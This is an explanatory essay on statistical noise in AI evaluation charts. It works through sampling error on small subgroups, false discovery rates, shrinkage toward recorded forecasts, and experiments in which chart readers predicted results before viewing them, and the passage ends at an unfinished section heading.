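# Does recording predictions before reading AI evaluation charts reduce false discoveries?

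## How noise in evaluation charts becomes a reported finding

AI companies and outside testers give a model problems, score its answers, and present the scores in tables and charts. Other people use these to decide whether the model has improved or become dangerous. But some of the patterns they see arise by chance from the particular problems and runs. Readers can guard against this with little effort by writing down what they expect before they open the results. In experiments where members of the public read scatterplots, this reduced false findings by roughly 12%. It is less clear whether it would help people who judge AI models.

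Suppose a company has just finished a new version of a language model. Its test suite includes 20 geometry questions. The old version answered 10 correctly and the new one answers 14, so the geometry score on the dashboard rises from 50% to 70%, the biggest increase on the screen. A reviewer notices the increase, reads two or three of the newly correct answers, and finds the reasoning convincing. The reviewer then writes in the draft report that the model has gained a new skill in spatial reasoning, without mentioning that there were only 20 questions.

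An evaluation, as the funder Open Philanthropy uses the word, is the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks for repeated use. The geometry category is a subgroup, which is a part of an evaluation reported separately, such as one topic, difficulty level or language. A capability report is a document in which a developer or outside evaluator states what a model can do, such as the system card a company publishes with a new model. A reviewer is anyone who reads evaluation results to judge a model, whether or not they work for the company that made it.

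Open Philanthropy points to "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to act, for example by pausing training or tightening security, if its model crosses a capability threshold. A reviewer who wrongly reports a new capability could trigger an expensive response, and one who fails to report a real capability could leave a hazard unaddressed.

### Sampling error in a 20-question score

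*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation, such as those 20 geometry questions, as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score on the chart is an estimate of the model's true average over that population. Sampling error is the difference between the two that comes from which questions and runs the evaluators happened to use.

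For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of questions. On 20 questions, it is 11 percentage points at a score of 50% and 10 points at 70%. If the two versions face separately drawn questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 15 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the 20-point gain is compatible with a true change anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 50-point gain. If both versions had a true accuracy of 60%, the newer one would score at least 20 points higher than the older about 13% of the time.

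More often, both versions answer the same 20 questions, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed. The chart shows the same four-question improvement whether the new version gained seven correct answers and lost three, or gained four and lost none. Neither result is much evidence of a new skill. If chance alone decided whether each change was a gain or a loss, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as seven to three, in either direction, about a third of the time, and four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

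The standard formula can hide this. With four questions gained and none lost, Miller's version for paired scores gives an interval of roughly +2 to +38 points, which excludes zero and looks like a finding. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed by simulation that this approximation usually makes error bars too narrow when there are few questions. On a real 20-question benchmark of tool use, some of the resulting intervals ran outside the range from 0 to 100% and others had zero width. For a single score, the paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which puts the old version's geometry accuracy between 30% and 70% and the new version's between 48% and 85%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a statistics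 package built for small evaluations that gives no statistics below 15 items.

Rerunning the same questions removes only part of the noise in a score. Miller splits a score's variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's inconsistency on each question. If the model's chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, unlimited reruns remove two thirds of the variance. On 20 questions, that still leaves a standard error of 6.5 points on each score. The standard error is larger when questions come in related batches, such as several about one diagram. In one of Miller's real examples, correcting for this tripled the standard error.

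How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is claiming. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. With enough reruns, the reviewer could be quite sure that the new version does better on these 20 questions. But "a new skill in spatial reasoning" is a claim about generalized accuracy, and 20 questions are a small sample for that claim no matter how many times the model answers them.

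### False discoveries and missed discoveries

A false discovery is a reported pattern that does not exist in the process that produced the data. If the geometry rise came from a lucky draw, the reviewer's sentence is one. (The scores can also rise for real and still mislead, because the new version trained on the test questions or because an AI grader favours longer answers. Those are faults in the test itself, and the term does not cover them.)

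The false discovery rate is the share of reported patterns that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) formally define it for findings about AI behaviour as the number of false patterns reported divided by the total number reported (or by one, if there are none), averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure. They measured rates from 0.4 to 0.95 for automated methods in which language models search for behaviour patterns in other models. These rates describe software, not human reviewers, but part of the diagnosis also applies to the geometry example. A few striking outputs do not establish a pattern, and the reviewer's only evidence was two or three good answers.

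The false discovery rate, the share of reported patterns that are false, is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, the chance that a comparison looks interesting when nothing has changed. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 subgroups using a rule that has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects half of all real changes. If 20 subgroups really changed, the reviewer reports about 10 true patterns and 4 false ones, a false discovery rate of 29%. If only 5 really changed, the reviewer reports two or three true patterns and almost five false ones, a rate of about 66%.

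A missed discovery is a real pattern that the reader dismisses or does not report. Reviewers could eliminate false discoveries by reporting nothing, so a safeguard should be judged on both kinds of error. Madras and colleagues tested a safeguard that used half of each method's allotted queries to retest its candidate patterns with fresh outputs, and kept only those with strong evidence. False discoveries fell to around the 10% target, but true discoveries also fell by 36% on average. Real patterns in small subgroups can be missed even without such a filter. For example, if a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the new version will score no higher than the old one on 20 fresh questions nearly a third of the time.

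### Why many comparisons breed false findings

The geometry bar showed the biggest jump on a dashboard with many bars, and with more bars, at least one is more likely to jump by chance. Suppose each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the customary threshold in scientific publishing. Across ten such comparisons, if they are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) use this arithmetic in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* to explain why slicing and re-plotting data so easily turns up spurious patterns. A reviewer judging by eye may well apply a looser threshold than 5%. If they report any 20-point rise on 20 questions, the 13% chance worked out above grows to about 75% over ten unchanged categories.

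Real comparisons often overlap, which can lower these figures somewhat. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six overlapping pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. Six independent tests would have done so 26% of the time, and the intended rate was 5%. On real scores from six open models, five of the fifteen pairwise differences passed the usual threshold, and three still did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

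Corrections like that need a count of the comparisons, and a person scanning a dashboard does not keep one. The reviewer glances at forty bars, pauses at one, and remembers having looked at one. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, describe an experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues in which people explored synthetic data through charts and noted their insights. The average false discovery rate was 74%. (The paper by Koonchanok and colleagues gives "up to 60%" for the same work. Either is high.)

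The phrase "forking paths" in that title comes from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. It describes an analyst who tries many ways of analyzing the data and reports one that produced a finding, usually without intending to deceive. AI testing allows unusually many such choices because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring (giving too much weight to the first value stated) under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording and analysis rule. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher free to choose among the combinations could have published almost any conclusion.

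### Having, recording and being bound by a prediction

Asking people for their priors is one of the remedies that Pu and Kay call promising and underexplored. A prior is what a person believes about a quantity before seeing new data, including how unsure they are. For example, a reviewer who knows that the new version differs from the old one only by some extra training on code might expect geometry to stay at 50%, give or take five points. Belief elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state their beliefs. Koonchanok and colleagues had participants tilt a trend line on a scatterplot to show the relationship they expected, and move a slider to show how uncertain they were.

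A recorded prediction is a prior that someone commits to in writing before seeing the results. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a regulatory use for such predictions. An administrator would choose a set of evaluations and have the developer predict the results without running the evaluations. If the predictions were inaccurate, a regulator could trust the developer's safety claims less or demand more thorough testing.

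In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan, not just a predicted number, before they collect or examine the data. Readers can then tell confirmatory findings (tests of something stated in advance) from exploratory ones (patterns noticed along the way). *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a draft protocol of this kind for AI evaluations. It begins with a time-stamped plan and ends with a report that explains any departures from that plan.

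Having an expectation, recording it and being bound by it are different things. The geometry reviewer surely had some expectation already. If it isn't written down, it can shift once the reviewer sees the chart, until 70% seems close to what they would have guessed. Writing down "50%, give or take five" prevents this, and the reviewer then has to ask whether 20 questions are enough to justify abandoning that prediction. The reviewer can still decide that they are and write the same sentence. Being bound requires rules for the report. For example, patterns that nobody predicted might have to go under an "exploratory" heading or wait for a second set of questions. The rules can be loose; Carro and colleagues accept any deviation from the plan that the evaluators can clearly explain.

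Participants in the scatterplot experiments recorded a prediction but could still conclude whatever they liked, so any benefit came from making the prediction or from seeing it beside the data. A preregistered study adds a detailed plan and readers who can check the paper against it. If such studies report fewer positive results, the written hypothesis may explain little of the reduction. A rule can also restrict what researchers report without requiring a prediction, for example by forbidding a separate sentence about any subgroup of fewer than 100 questions.

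Do reviewers who commit to a written prediction before seeing evaluation results report a smaller share of false discoveries than reviewers who see the same results without predicting first? How many more real patterns do those who predict first miss?

Most of the evidence addresses parts of that question. Statistical theory shows when a prior improves a noisy estimate. The chart-reading experiments isolate the act of predicting, but their participants were crowdworkers judging everyday relationships, such as the one between a programmer's income and free time. Preregistration in other sciences provides evidence about the combined effect of recording predictions and being held to them. Forecasts of AI benchmark results show whether people's expectations about new models are accurate enough to rely on, and published capability reports show how small the subgroups get and the pressure to comment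 on them.

A direct test would randomly assign AI reviewers to record predictions or not before reading results in which the experimenters had planted the real patterns. Searches of the web and of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, but they could easily have missed a small study or an unpublished company one. Official guidance does not settle the question either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define what they are measuring before they run anything, but leaves the interpretation of results out of the document's scope.

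## What statistical theory says a recorded prediction can do

A forecast helps only if the reviewer uses it afterwards, because it doesn't change the 20 geometry questions. The reviewer can average it with the score, which works even when the forecast is fairly poor. The reviewer can also use it to choose which subgroups to take seriously, but that requires some insight into where the model changed.

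### Averaging a forecast with a score

Suppose that before seeing the new version's 14 out of 20, the reviewer wrote "50%, give or take 10 points", meaning that the true accuracy should fall within 10 points of 50% about two times in three. Shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate towards an expected value, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. Call the score y, its sampling error s, the forecast m, the forecast's spread t and the true accuracy θ. If the reviewer gives the forecast a weight w, the combined estimate is

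w·m + (1 − w)·y.

Its expected squared error has two parts. The noise in the score contributes (1 − w)²s², since the reviewer keeps only a share 1 − w of it. The forecast contributes w²(m − θ)², since the estimate now leans towards m whether or not m is right. If the reviewer's stated spread is honest, (m − θ)² averages t² over many forecasts, and the total is smallest when

w = s²/(s² + t²).

Here s is about 11 points and t is 10, so the forecast gets 56% of the weight and the estimate falls from 70% to about 59%. The forecast has about the same effect as 24 earlier questions of which the model answered 12 correctly. Adding the 14 out of 20 gives 26 out of 44, also 59%.

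How wrong can the forecast be before the reviewer would have done better to ignore it? The raw score has an expected squared error of s². Shrinkage therefore helps when (1 − w)²s² + w²(m − θ)² is less than s². This rearranges to (m − θ)² < s²(2 − w)/w, and putting in the value of w gives

(m − θ)² < s² + 2t².

In the example, the right-hand side is 125 + 200 = 325, and its square root is about 18, so the forecast helps if the true accuracy is within about 18 points of 50%. The typical error without the forecast is 11 points. With the forecast, it is 5 points if the forecast is exactly right, 7.5 if it is 10 points off, and 17 if it is 30 points off.

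Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, give the same condition as a theorem and trace it to a 1994 study by Samaniego and Reneau. They point out that even a very bad forecast improves on the raw score if it is given a small enough weight. For example, a forecast three standard errors from the truth does no harm if the reviewer gives it a fifth of the weight. The forecaster does worse than the raw score only by being both "misguided" (making a poor forecast) and "stubborn" (giving it too much weight).

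Stubbornness here means stating too narrow a spread. If the reviewer had written "give or take five", the estimate would have dropped to 53% and the margin for error would have shrunk from 18 points to 13. The margin never falls below s, which is 11 points for a 20-question score, so a forecast within 11 points of the truth beats that score even if the reviewer ignores the score. Averaged over many forecasts, shrinkage helps even a somewhat overconfident forecaster, as long as their typical miss is below √(s² + 2t²). A typical miss of up to 1.4 times the stated spread t always meets that condition. Whether people forecast AI results that well has to be tested.

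The forecast also gets less weight when there are more questions, so it matters mainly for small subgroups and has little effect on headline scores. With 2,000 geometry questions instead of 20, s would be about 1 point and the same forecast would get about 1% of the weight.

How accurate an estimate is and how often it leads to false discoveries are separate questions. Suppose the reviewer reports a gain whenever the estimate is at least 10 points above the forecast of 50%. If the true accuracy is still 50%, the reviewer falsely reports a gain 25% of the time using the raw score and only 2% of the time using the shrunken estimate. But if the true accuracy has risen to 70%, the reviewer correctly reports a gain 89% of the time using the raw score and only 42% of the time using the shrunken estimate. The forecast is then 20 points too low, just outside the 18-point margin, and using the shrunken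 estimate makes the reviewer miss more real gains.

The reviewer could have achieved the same two error rates without a forecast by requiring 15 correct answers instead of 12. A forecast helps only when it differs between subgroups. If the developers trained the new version heavily on geometry, the reviewer might forecast 70% there and 50% in algebra. A score of 14 out of 20 would then match the geometry forecast but be surprisingly high for algebra.

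### Naming findings in advance

A reviewer can also use a prediction to narrow the search. Suppose a dashboard shows 40 subgroups, 4 of which really changed. The reviewer's rule detects half of real changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged subgroups. The reviewer can expect 2 true findings and 1.8 false ones (5% of 36), so about 47% of the findings would be false.

Now suppose the reviewer names 8 subgroups before opening the dashboard, agrees to report findings only from those, and includes 3 of the 4 real changes. The reviewer can expect 1.5 true findings and 0.25 false ones, so the false share falls to 14%. The fourth real change is outside the list, so the reviewer cannot report it however large it is.

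The improvement comes entirely from the reviewer's choice of subgroups. Real changes make up 10% of the dashboard but 37.5% of the reviewer's list. If the reviewer picked 8 subgroups without insight, the list would contain 0.8 real changes on average, and the expected counts would be 0.4 true findings and 0.36 false ones. There would be far fewer false findings because the reviewer would be reading less of the dashboard, but they would still make up 47% of all findings.

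Some ways of scoring reviewers would hide this. The formula that Madras and colleagues use scores an empty review as zero, so the average rate would fall from 44% for the full dashboard to about a quarter for 8 blind picks, simply because many reviews would be empty.

Researchers can also use a prediction without ignoring the other 32 subgroups. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2010) describes a method for genetics, where researchers test very large numbers of genetic variants at once. They give each hypothesis a weight, with a looser significance threshold for the ones they expect to be true and a stricter one for the rest. The overall error guarantee still holds as long as the weights average one. Informative weights substantially raise the chance of detecting real effects, and uninformative ones usually lower it only a little. When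 the weights come from outside knowledge, researchers have to fix them before looking at the results, which they can do by recording a prediction.

On the 40-subgroup dashboard, the reviewer could accept a 15% false-alarm rate in the 8 named subgroups and 2.5% in the other 32, which averages 5%. The table shows the expected results, assuming the usual bell-curve test and that all real changes are the same size.

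| Approach | True findings | False findings | Share false | Real changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for all 40 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47% | 2.0 |
| Only 8 named, 3 of them real | 1.5 | 0.25 | 14% | 2.5 |
| Only 8 named, picked blindly | 0.4 | 0.36 | 47% | 3.6 |
| Looser rule for 8 named, 3 of them real | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38% | 1.5 |
| Looser rule for 8 named, picked blindly | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% | 2.2 |

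When the picks are good, weighting produces fewer false findings and misses fewer true ones than the plain rule, but it loses about a tenth of the true findings when the picks are blind. It also leaves many more false findings than strict naming, and the reviewer has to run a test on each subgroup instead of judging the bars by eye.

### Shrinkage without a forecaster

A reviewer can also shrink scores without a forecast. A hierarchical model estimates the subgroups' average score and how much their true scores differ, then pulls each subgroup's score towards that average, moving the noisiest scores the most. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that m and t come from the other subgroups instead of from a person.

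Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a hierarchical model handles the multiple-comparisons problem better than the usual corrections do. It changes the estimates themselves, while the usual corrections only widen the intervals around them. In their example, eight New Jersey high schools each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test. One school showed a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Because the eight results varied little more than they would by chance, the model reduced that estimate to 11 points.

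Gelman and colleagues then simulated eight schools whose true effects differed slightly, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair 1,000 times. With standard tests, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right school ahead. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those were right. The chance of at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs fell from 47% to 5%. But correct claims also fell, from about 4.4% of all comparisons to about 0.45%. When the true effects were twice as spread out, the model still produced less than a third as many correct claims as the standard tests. They acknowledge that making comparisons more reliable means claiming confidence in fewer of them. But the model adjusts to its data. On mathematics scores for US states, where the real differences are large, it supported confident claims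 about more comparisons than the official correction did.

Gelman and colleagues also object to how the standard corrections define a false finding. They doubt that two schools ever have exactly equal effects, and they worry more about reporting an effect in the wrong direction or badly overstating its size. Two versions of an AI model are likewise unlikely to have exactly the same true accuracy in geometry, so a false discovery there is better understood as a reported gain that is really a loss or is too small to matter.

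*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) adds that shrinkage has a practical advantage because it still works when nobody has counted the comparisons. However, shrinkage doesn't guarantee an error rate, so the analyst can only estimate one by simulation. With few subgroups, it is also hard to estimate how much they really differ, so a prior from outside the data is more useful.

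AI testers already use these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting them, including to evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, used one to pool results across five tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses them to decide when an evaluation has run long enough. NIST found that a related family of models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured the uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions.

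Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) come closest to showing what a human forecast would add, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used a benchmark collection of 9,324 questions in 34 task types, and had the answers of Microsoft's model phi-4 to all of them. They repeatedly sampled about 27 questions per type and checked how well various methods recovered phi-4's accuracy on the full set. The raw scores had a typical error of 8.2 points. Shrinking all 34 scores towards a common average barely helped. Shrinking each towards its own expected value, based on how often earlier models had answered that type's questions correctly, reduced the error to 6.7 points. Their full method, which also corrected for unusually hard or easy samples and used the grouping of task types into benchmarks, reduced it to 5.9.

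Shrinking towards the common average did so little because most of the benefit comes from knowing something about each subgroup in particular. When the spread is accurate, the typical error after shrinkage is st/√(s² + t²). If subgroups' true scores typically differ from their average by about 20 points, shrinking a 20-question score towards that average only reduces the error from 11.2 points to 9.8. Shrinking it towards an expected value for that subgroup reduces the error to 7.5 points if the expected value is typically off by 10 points, and to 4.6 if it is typically off by 5.

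A reviewer's forecast could supply that knowledge, but so can the records of earlier models. Kawano and colleagues used no human forecasts. Using the answers of just one small, general-purpose earlier model reduced the error to 7.2 points. Using the answers of a model specialized in mathematics reduced it only to 7.8, although they matched phi-4's answers to individual questions about as well as the general-purpose model's did. The specialized model was strong on mathematics and weak on following instructions, so it was a poor guide to how phi-4's accuracy varied between task types. A human forecaster who knows one area well could mislead in the same way.

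People have more to offer when they know something the records don't contain, such as what the developers changed in training, or when a test is too new to have records. They can also help where nobody would otherwise fit a statistical model, which may be the usual case. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

If a reviewer forecasts every subgroup, a statistician can enter the forecasts into a hierarchical model as the subgroups' expected values. The model estimates from the results how closely the forecasts track the scores. It gives poor forecasts little weight, so the reviewer's overconfidence does less harm. The reviewer also doesn't have to state how far off the forecasts might be, which people find hard. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for turning beliefs into priors with 17 analysts new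 to this kind of statistics. Their priors were closer to their own expectations when they described the data they expected to see than when they set a model's parameters directly. A reviewer who forecasts percent correct is also describing expected data.

### Reading a chart as a check on imagined data

When a reviewer glances at a dashboard, a written forecast can help only by changing how they see the chart, because reviewers don't stop to compute a weighted average of the forecast and the data.

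In *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) propose that people who look at a chart imagine, often without noticing, data from some process that seems reasonable to them, and compare the chart with those data. A pattern is surprising when the real data don't look like the imagined data. Statisticians make this comparison explicitly when they check a model by simulating datasets of the same size and shape as the real one and looking for differences.

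On this account, the geometry reviewer's mistake was to compare the 70% score with exactly 50% rather than with the range of scores an unchanged model could get. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets at least 14 out of 20 about 6% of the time. If the reviewer is also unsure of the forecast by 10 points, the chance doubles to about 12%. Writing "50%, give or take 10" gives the reviewer a definite standard of comparison, but it doesn't show how much a 20-question score varies by chance, which simulated charts could. In a "lineup", a technique that Hullman and Gelman discuss, a viewer tries to pick out the real chart from a set of charts that show only chance variation. If the real dashboard doesn't stand out among 19 simulated ones, the reviewer has little reason to report anything from it.

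The theory also suggests how a forecast could backfire. Hullman and Gelman warn that asking people for their beliefs may make them dwell on those beliefs more, which could help or harm. They also describe a common tendency to react too strongly to small samples and too weakly to large ones. The correct weight on the "give or take 10" forecast falls from 56% at 20 questions to 1% at 2,000. A reviewer who gives the forecast a weight of one third in both cases will react too strongly to the result from 20 questions and too weakly to the result from 2,000.

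It is unclear whether people read charts this way. VanderPlas (2021) replied in *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks* that the account as presented is difficult to test or falsify. The complaint is fair, because almost any reaction to a chart fits some imagined model. Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) also found in *Trust Your Gut* that people often outperformed the statistical ideal when the sample was misleading. Experimenters can still test the account's implication that stating an expectation before looking at a chart should change what people conclude.

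### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

So far a false discovery and a missed one have counted equally, and in safety work they seldom do. Let p be the probability, given everything the reviewer knows, that a model really has a dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing the danger. Raising a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The warning is worth raising when pM > (1 − p)F, or

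p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should warn when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the reviewer should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. Most of the warnings from a reviewer who follows that second rule correctly could be false, and a lower false discovery rate would then mean that the reviewer was warning too rarely.

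Strict naming had the lowest share of false findings in the 40-subgroup example, at 14%. Compared with applying the same rule to everything, it produces 1.55 fewer false findings but misses 0.5 more real ones. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, strict naming is the worse of these two policies. Weighting does better than strict naming once a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, because it still tests the unnamed subgroups. *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (2015) describes a formal version of this idea, with error rates in which some false positives count more than others.

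The forecast itself can determine whether a reviewer issues a warning. Suppose the 20 questions test knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, the model gets 14 right, and the company treats a true accuracy above 70% as dangerous. A reviewer with no forecast, who considered every accuracy equally likely beforehand, would put the chance that the model is over the line at about 45%. A reviewer who forecast 50%, give or take 10 points, would put it at about 7%. If missing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is a 9% chance, so only the reviewer without a forecast warns. If the forecast was sound, not warning was the right choice given the odds. But if it came from a habit of assuming that new models resemble old ones, the reviewer may have explained away the first sign of a real jump.

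Luettgau and colleagues argue that if a fixed capability threshold is 25% on some benchmark, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming. They call for decision rules based on probabilities. The formula using F and M is one way to set such a rule, though both values are hard to estimate and people will disagree about them.

If a warning only triggers another 200 questions, F is small, and even a 1% chance of danger may justify it. A warning that delays a release has a much larger F and needs stronger evidence. A reviewer can therefore send weak signals for retesting and still be strict about what goes into the final report.

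A reviewer who worries about missing a danger may also be tempted to inflate the forecast, writing 65% when they expect 50%. This mixes the reviewer's belief with their fear and makes the record unreliable for checking the accuracy of the forecasts later. The warning threshold should account for the harm of a miss instead.

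## Experiments that asked chart readers to predict first

In ordinary work, nobody can be certain which of a reviewer's findings are false, because nobody knows the model's true accuracy on each topic. Experimenters solve this by creating data with known patterns and added noise, then comparing those patterns with what people report from the charts. Most of these experiments measured how often people mistake noise for a real pattern without any intervention. Only one randomly assigned people to predict first or not, then checked whether their findings were true.

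### How much noise people report

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, gave 28 participants a charting tool and synthetic data on sleep and shopping habits. The participants, whom Hullman and Gelman describe as moderately experienced analysts, explored the data freely and noted any observations they thought reliable. The researchers tracked their eye movements and questioned them afterwards to also count the comparisons they made but didn't mention.

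*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of class slides on the paper, describes the design in more detail. The dataset had ten attributes and contained five correlated pairs, which the researchers had picked at random. Participants reported about 5.5 insights each and made about 22 further comparisons that they did not report. A reviewer who glances at forty bars and remembers one similarly makes comparisons that go unreported.

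Over 60% of the reported insights were wrong, counting incorrect claims that two things were unrelated. Pu and Kay quote a figure of 74% for the same experiment, which seems to differ because it is a false discovery rate, the share of claimed patterns that were false.

Ten attributes make 45 pairs, and only one pair in nine was truly correlated. Someone who named pairs at random would have been wrong about 89% of the time, so the participants did get something from the charts. Their knowledge of sleep or shopping could not have helped them much, because the real relationships were random. According to the slides, neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts correlated significantly with accuracy, though with 28 people only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

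Statistical tests reduced false discoveries. When the researchers tested each reported insight on the same data, 11% of those that passed were false. The rate was 4.6% when they tested on fresh data, and 6% when they tested on the original data and corrected for every comparison, including the ones people never mentioned. This correction requires a record of where people looked, which few companies will have for their reviewers.

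People seem to make fewer mistakes when they start with a definite question. In an experiment by Battle and Heer, participants used commercial charting software to answer set questions, such as which part of an aircraft gets damaged most often, and at most a quarter of their answers were wrong. But that is an error rate on questions with a few possible answers, not a false discovery rate, and those participants may also have been better with data.

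### Payoffs and uncertainty displays

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, questioned how much the 60% figure shows. Zgraggen's participants lost nothing by reporting a false insight, so they may have reported anything that looked promising. They also had to guess from their charts how uncertain the averages were.

Sarma and colleagues asked 180 crowdworkers to act as business analysts. In each of 30 rounds, a participant saw 12, 16 or 20 charts, one for each sales region, and marked each region as profitable or not. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the region's 200 stores. About 70% of the regions were not really profitable. The geometry reviewer is in a similar position, with many categories on screen and 20 observations behind each one.

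Participants won 50 points for marking a profitable region as profitable and lost 40 for missing one. They won 10 points for marking an unprofitable region as unprofitable and lost 150 for marking one as profitable. A false alarm scored 160 points less than the right answer, and a miss scored 90 less. By the rule F/(F + M), a participant should have called a region profitable only when at least 64% sure.

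One group of 60 saw only dots for the individual stores. A second saw the average with a 50% confidence interval, and a third saw a curve showing how likely each value of the average was. The researchers compared the groups with a simple rule that tests each region separately and ignores how many regions there are, which had a false discovery rate of about 45%. People who saw dots did worse than the rule. Those who saw intervals had a rate of 39%, and those who saw curves had a rate of 34%. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would have kept the rate between 5% and 17%.

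The participants hardly adjusted for the number of charts. Their chance of a false positive stayed about the same whether they saw 12 charts or 20. Only two of the 180 described allowing for the number in advance, while more became cautious after losing points. An AI reviewer seldom gets that kind of feedback, because nobody later tells them which findings were noise.

Many participants would have done better by marking every region unprofitable, which would have lost about 80 points in a 16-chart round. The simple rule lost roughly 250 points per round, and about 80% of the people who saw only dots did worse than the rule.

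Everyone in the experiment faced the same payoffs, so the results can't show whether the payoffs made people more careful. They do show that the display affected the number of false positives, although the groups with fewer false positives also found fewer of the profitable regions. Hullman and Gelman describe related experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with novice analysts. Those who saw individual data points were less than a fifth as likely as others to report an effect without mentioning its size, and their responses depended more on whether a chart showed 50 records or 1,000. A dashboard that shows only bars for average scores leaves out both the points and the intervals.

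### What people do when they can draw a prediction

For *Data Prophecy* (2021), Koonchanok, Baser and colleagues built PredictMe, a charting tool that lets people draw what they expect before they see the data. A new chart shows only labelled axes. The user can stretch the bars of a bar chart, draw a trend or paint a cloud of points, then click "See Data" to show the real values beside the drawing.

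The researchers recruited 24 people with some experience of data analysis and gave half of them this tool. The other half used the same tool without the drawing feature, but their charts also started blank, so they could say a prediction aloud before clicking. Everyone explored two datasets, one on graduate admissions and one on popular songs, for about half an hour each while thinking aloud.

People with the drawing feature nearly always used it, even though it was optional. They made a prediction before seeing the data in 93.6% of their queries (lines of inquiry that could involve several charts). The other group did so in 66.4% of theirs, so the experiment compares drawing predictions with often speaking them. In 14.7% of queries, people without the drawing feature stated an expectation only after the data had appeared, compared with 2.7% for people who had it.

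Drawing a prediction also seems to have made people less likely to believe afterwards that they had been right. People who could draw said that the data contradicted them in 41.7% of queries, compared with 27.2% for those who could not, and they judged their predictions accurate less often (23.5% against 33%). This is consistent with the worry that unrecorded expectations shift towards the result, but a drawing is also more specific than a spoken guess, so it can be wrong in more ways.

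However, participants asked to predict first explored the data less. They made an average of 22.6 queries with 1.1 charts per query, compared with 33.1 queries and 1.4 charts per query in the other group. That comes to roughly 25 charts per person instead of 46. Remarks about patterns in the data on screen made up 16.4% of their reactions, compared with 31.1% in the other group. They selected points in one chart to see where those points fell in another during 7.3% of queries, compared with 33.6% in the other group.

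We can't tell from the study whether that trade was worthwhile, because the researchers did not score whether any finding was true. If the missing observations were mostly noise, the tool worked as intended. If they were a representative sample of what people would otherwise have reported, people found less but the share of false findings stayed the same, as with the reviewer who picks 8 subgroups blindly. With 12 people in each group, the researchers treated all of these differences as preliminary.

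Both groups spent almost the same time on each query, just under a minute and a half. People who could draw their predictions spent about 40 seconds of that time doing so, and about 20 seconds less than the other group looking at the data. A reviewer with an afternoon to read a dashboard of 200 subgroups may not get through all of them if each one needs a forecast.

### An experiment that checked the answers

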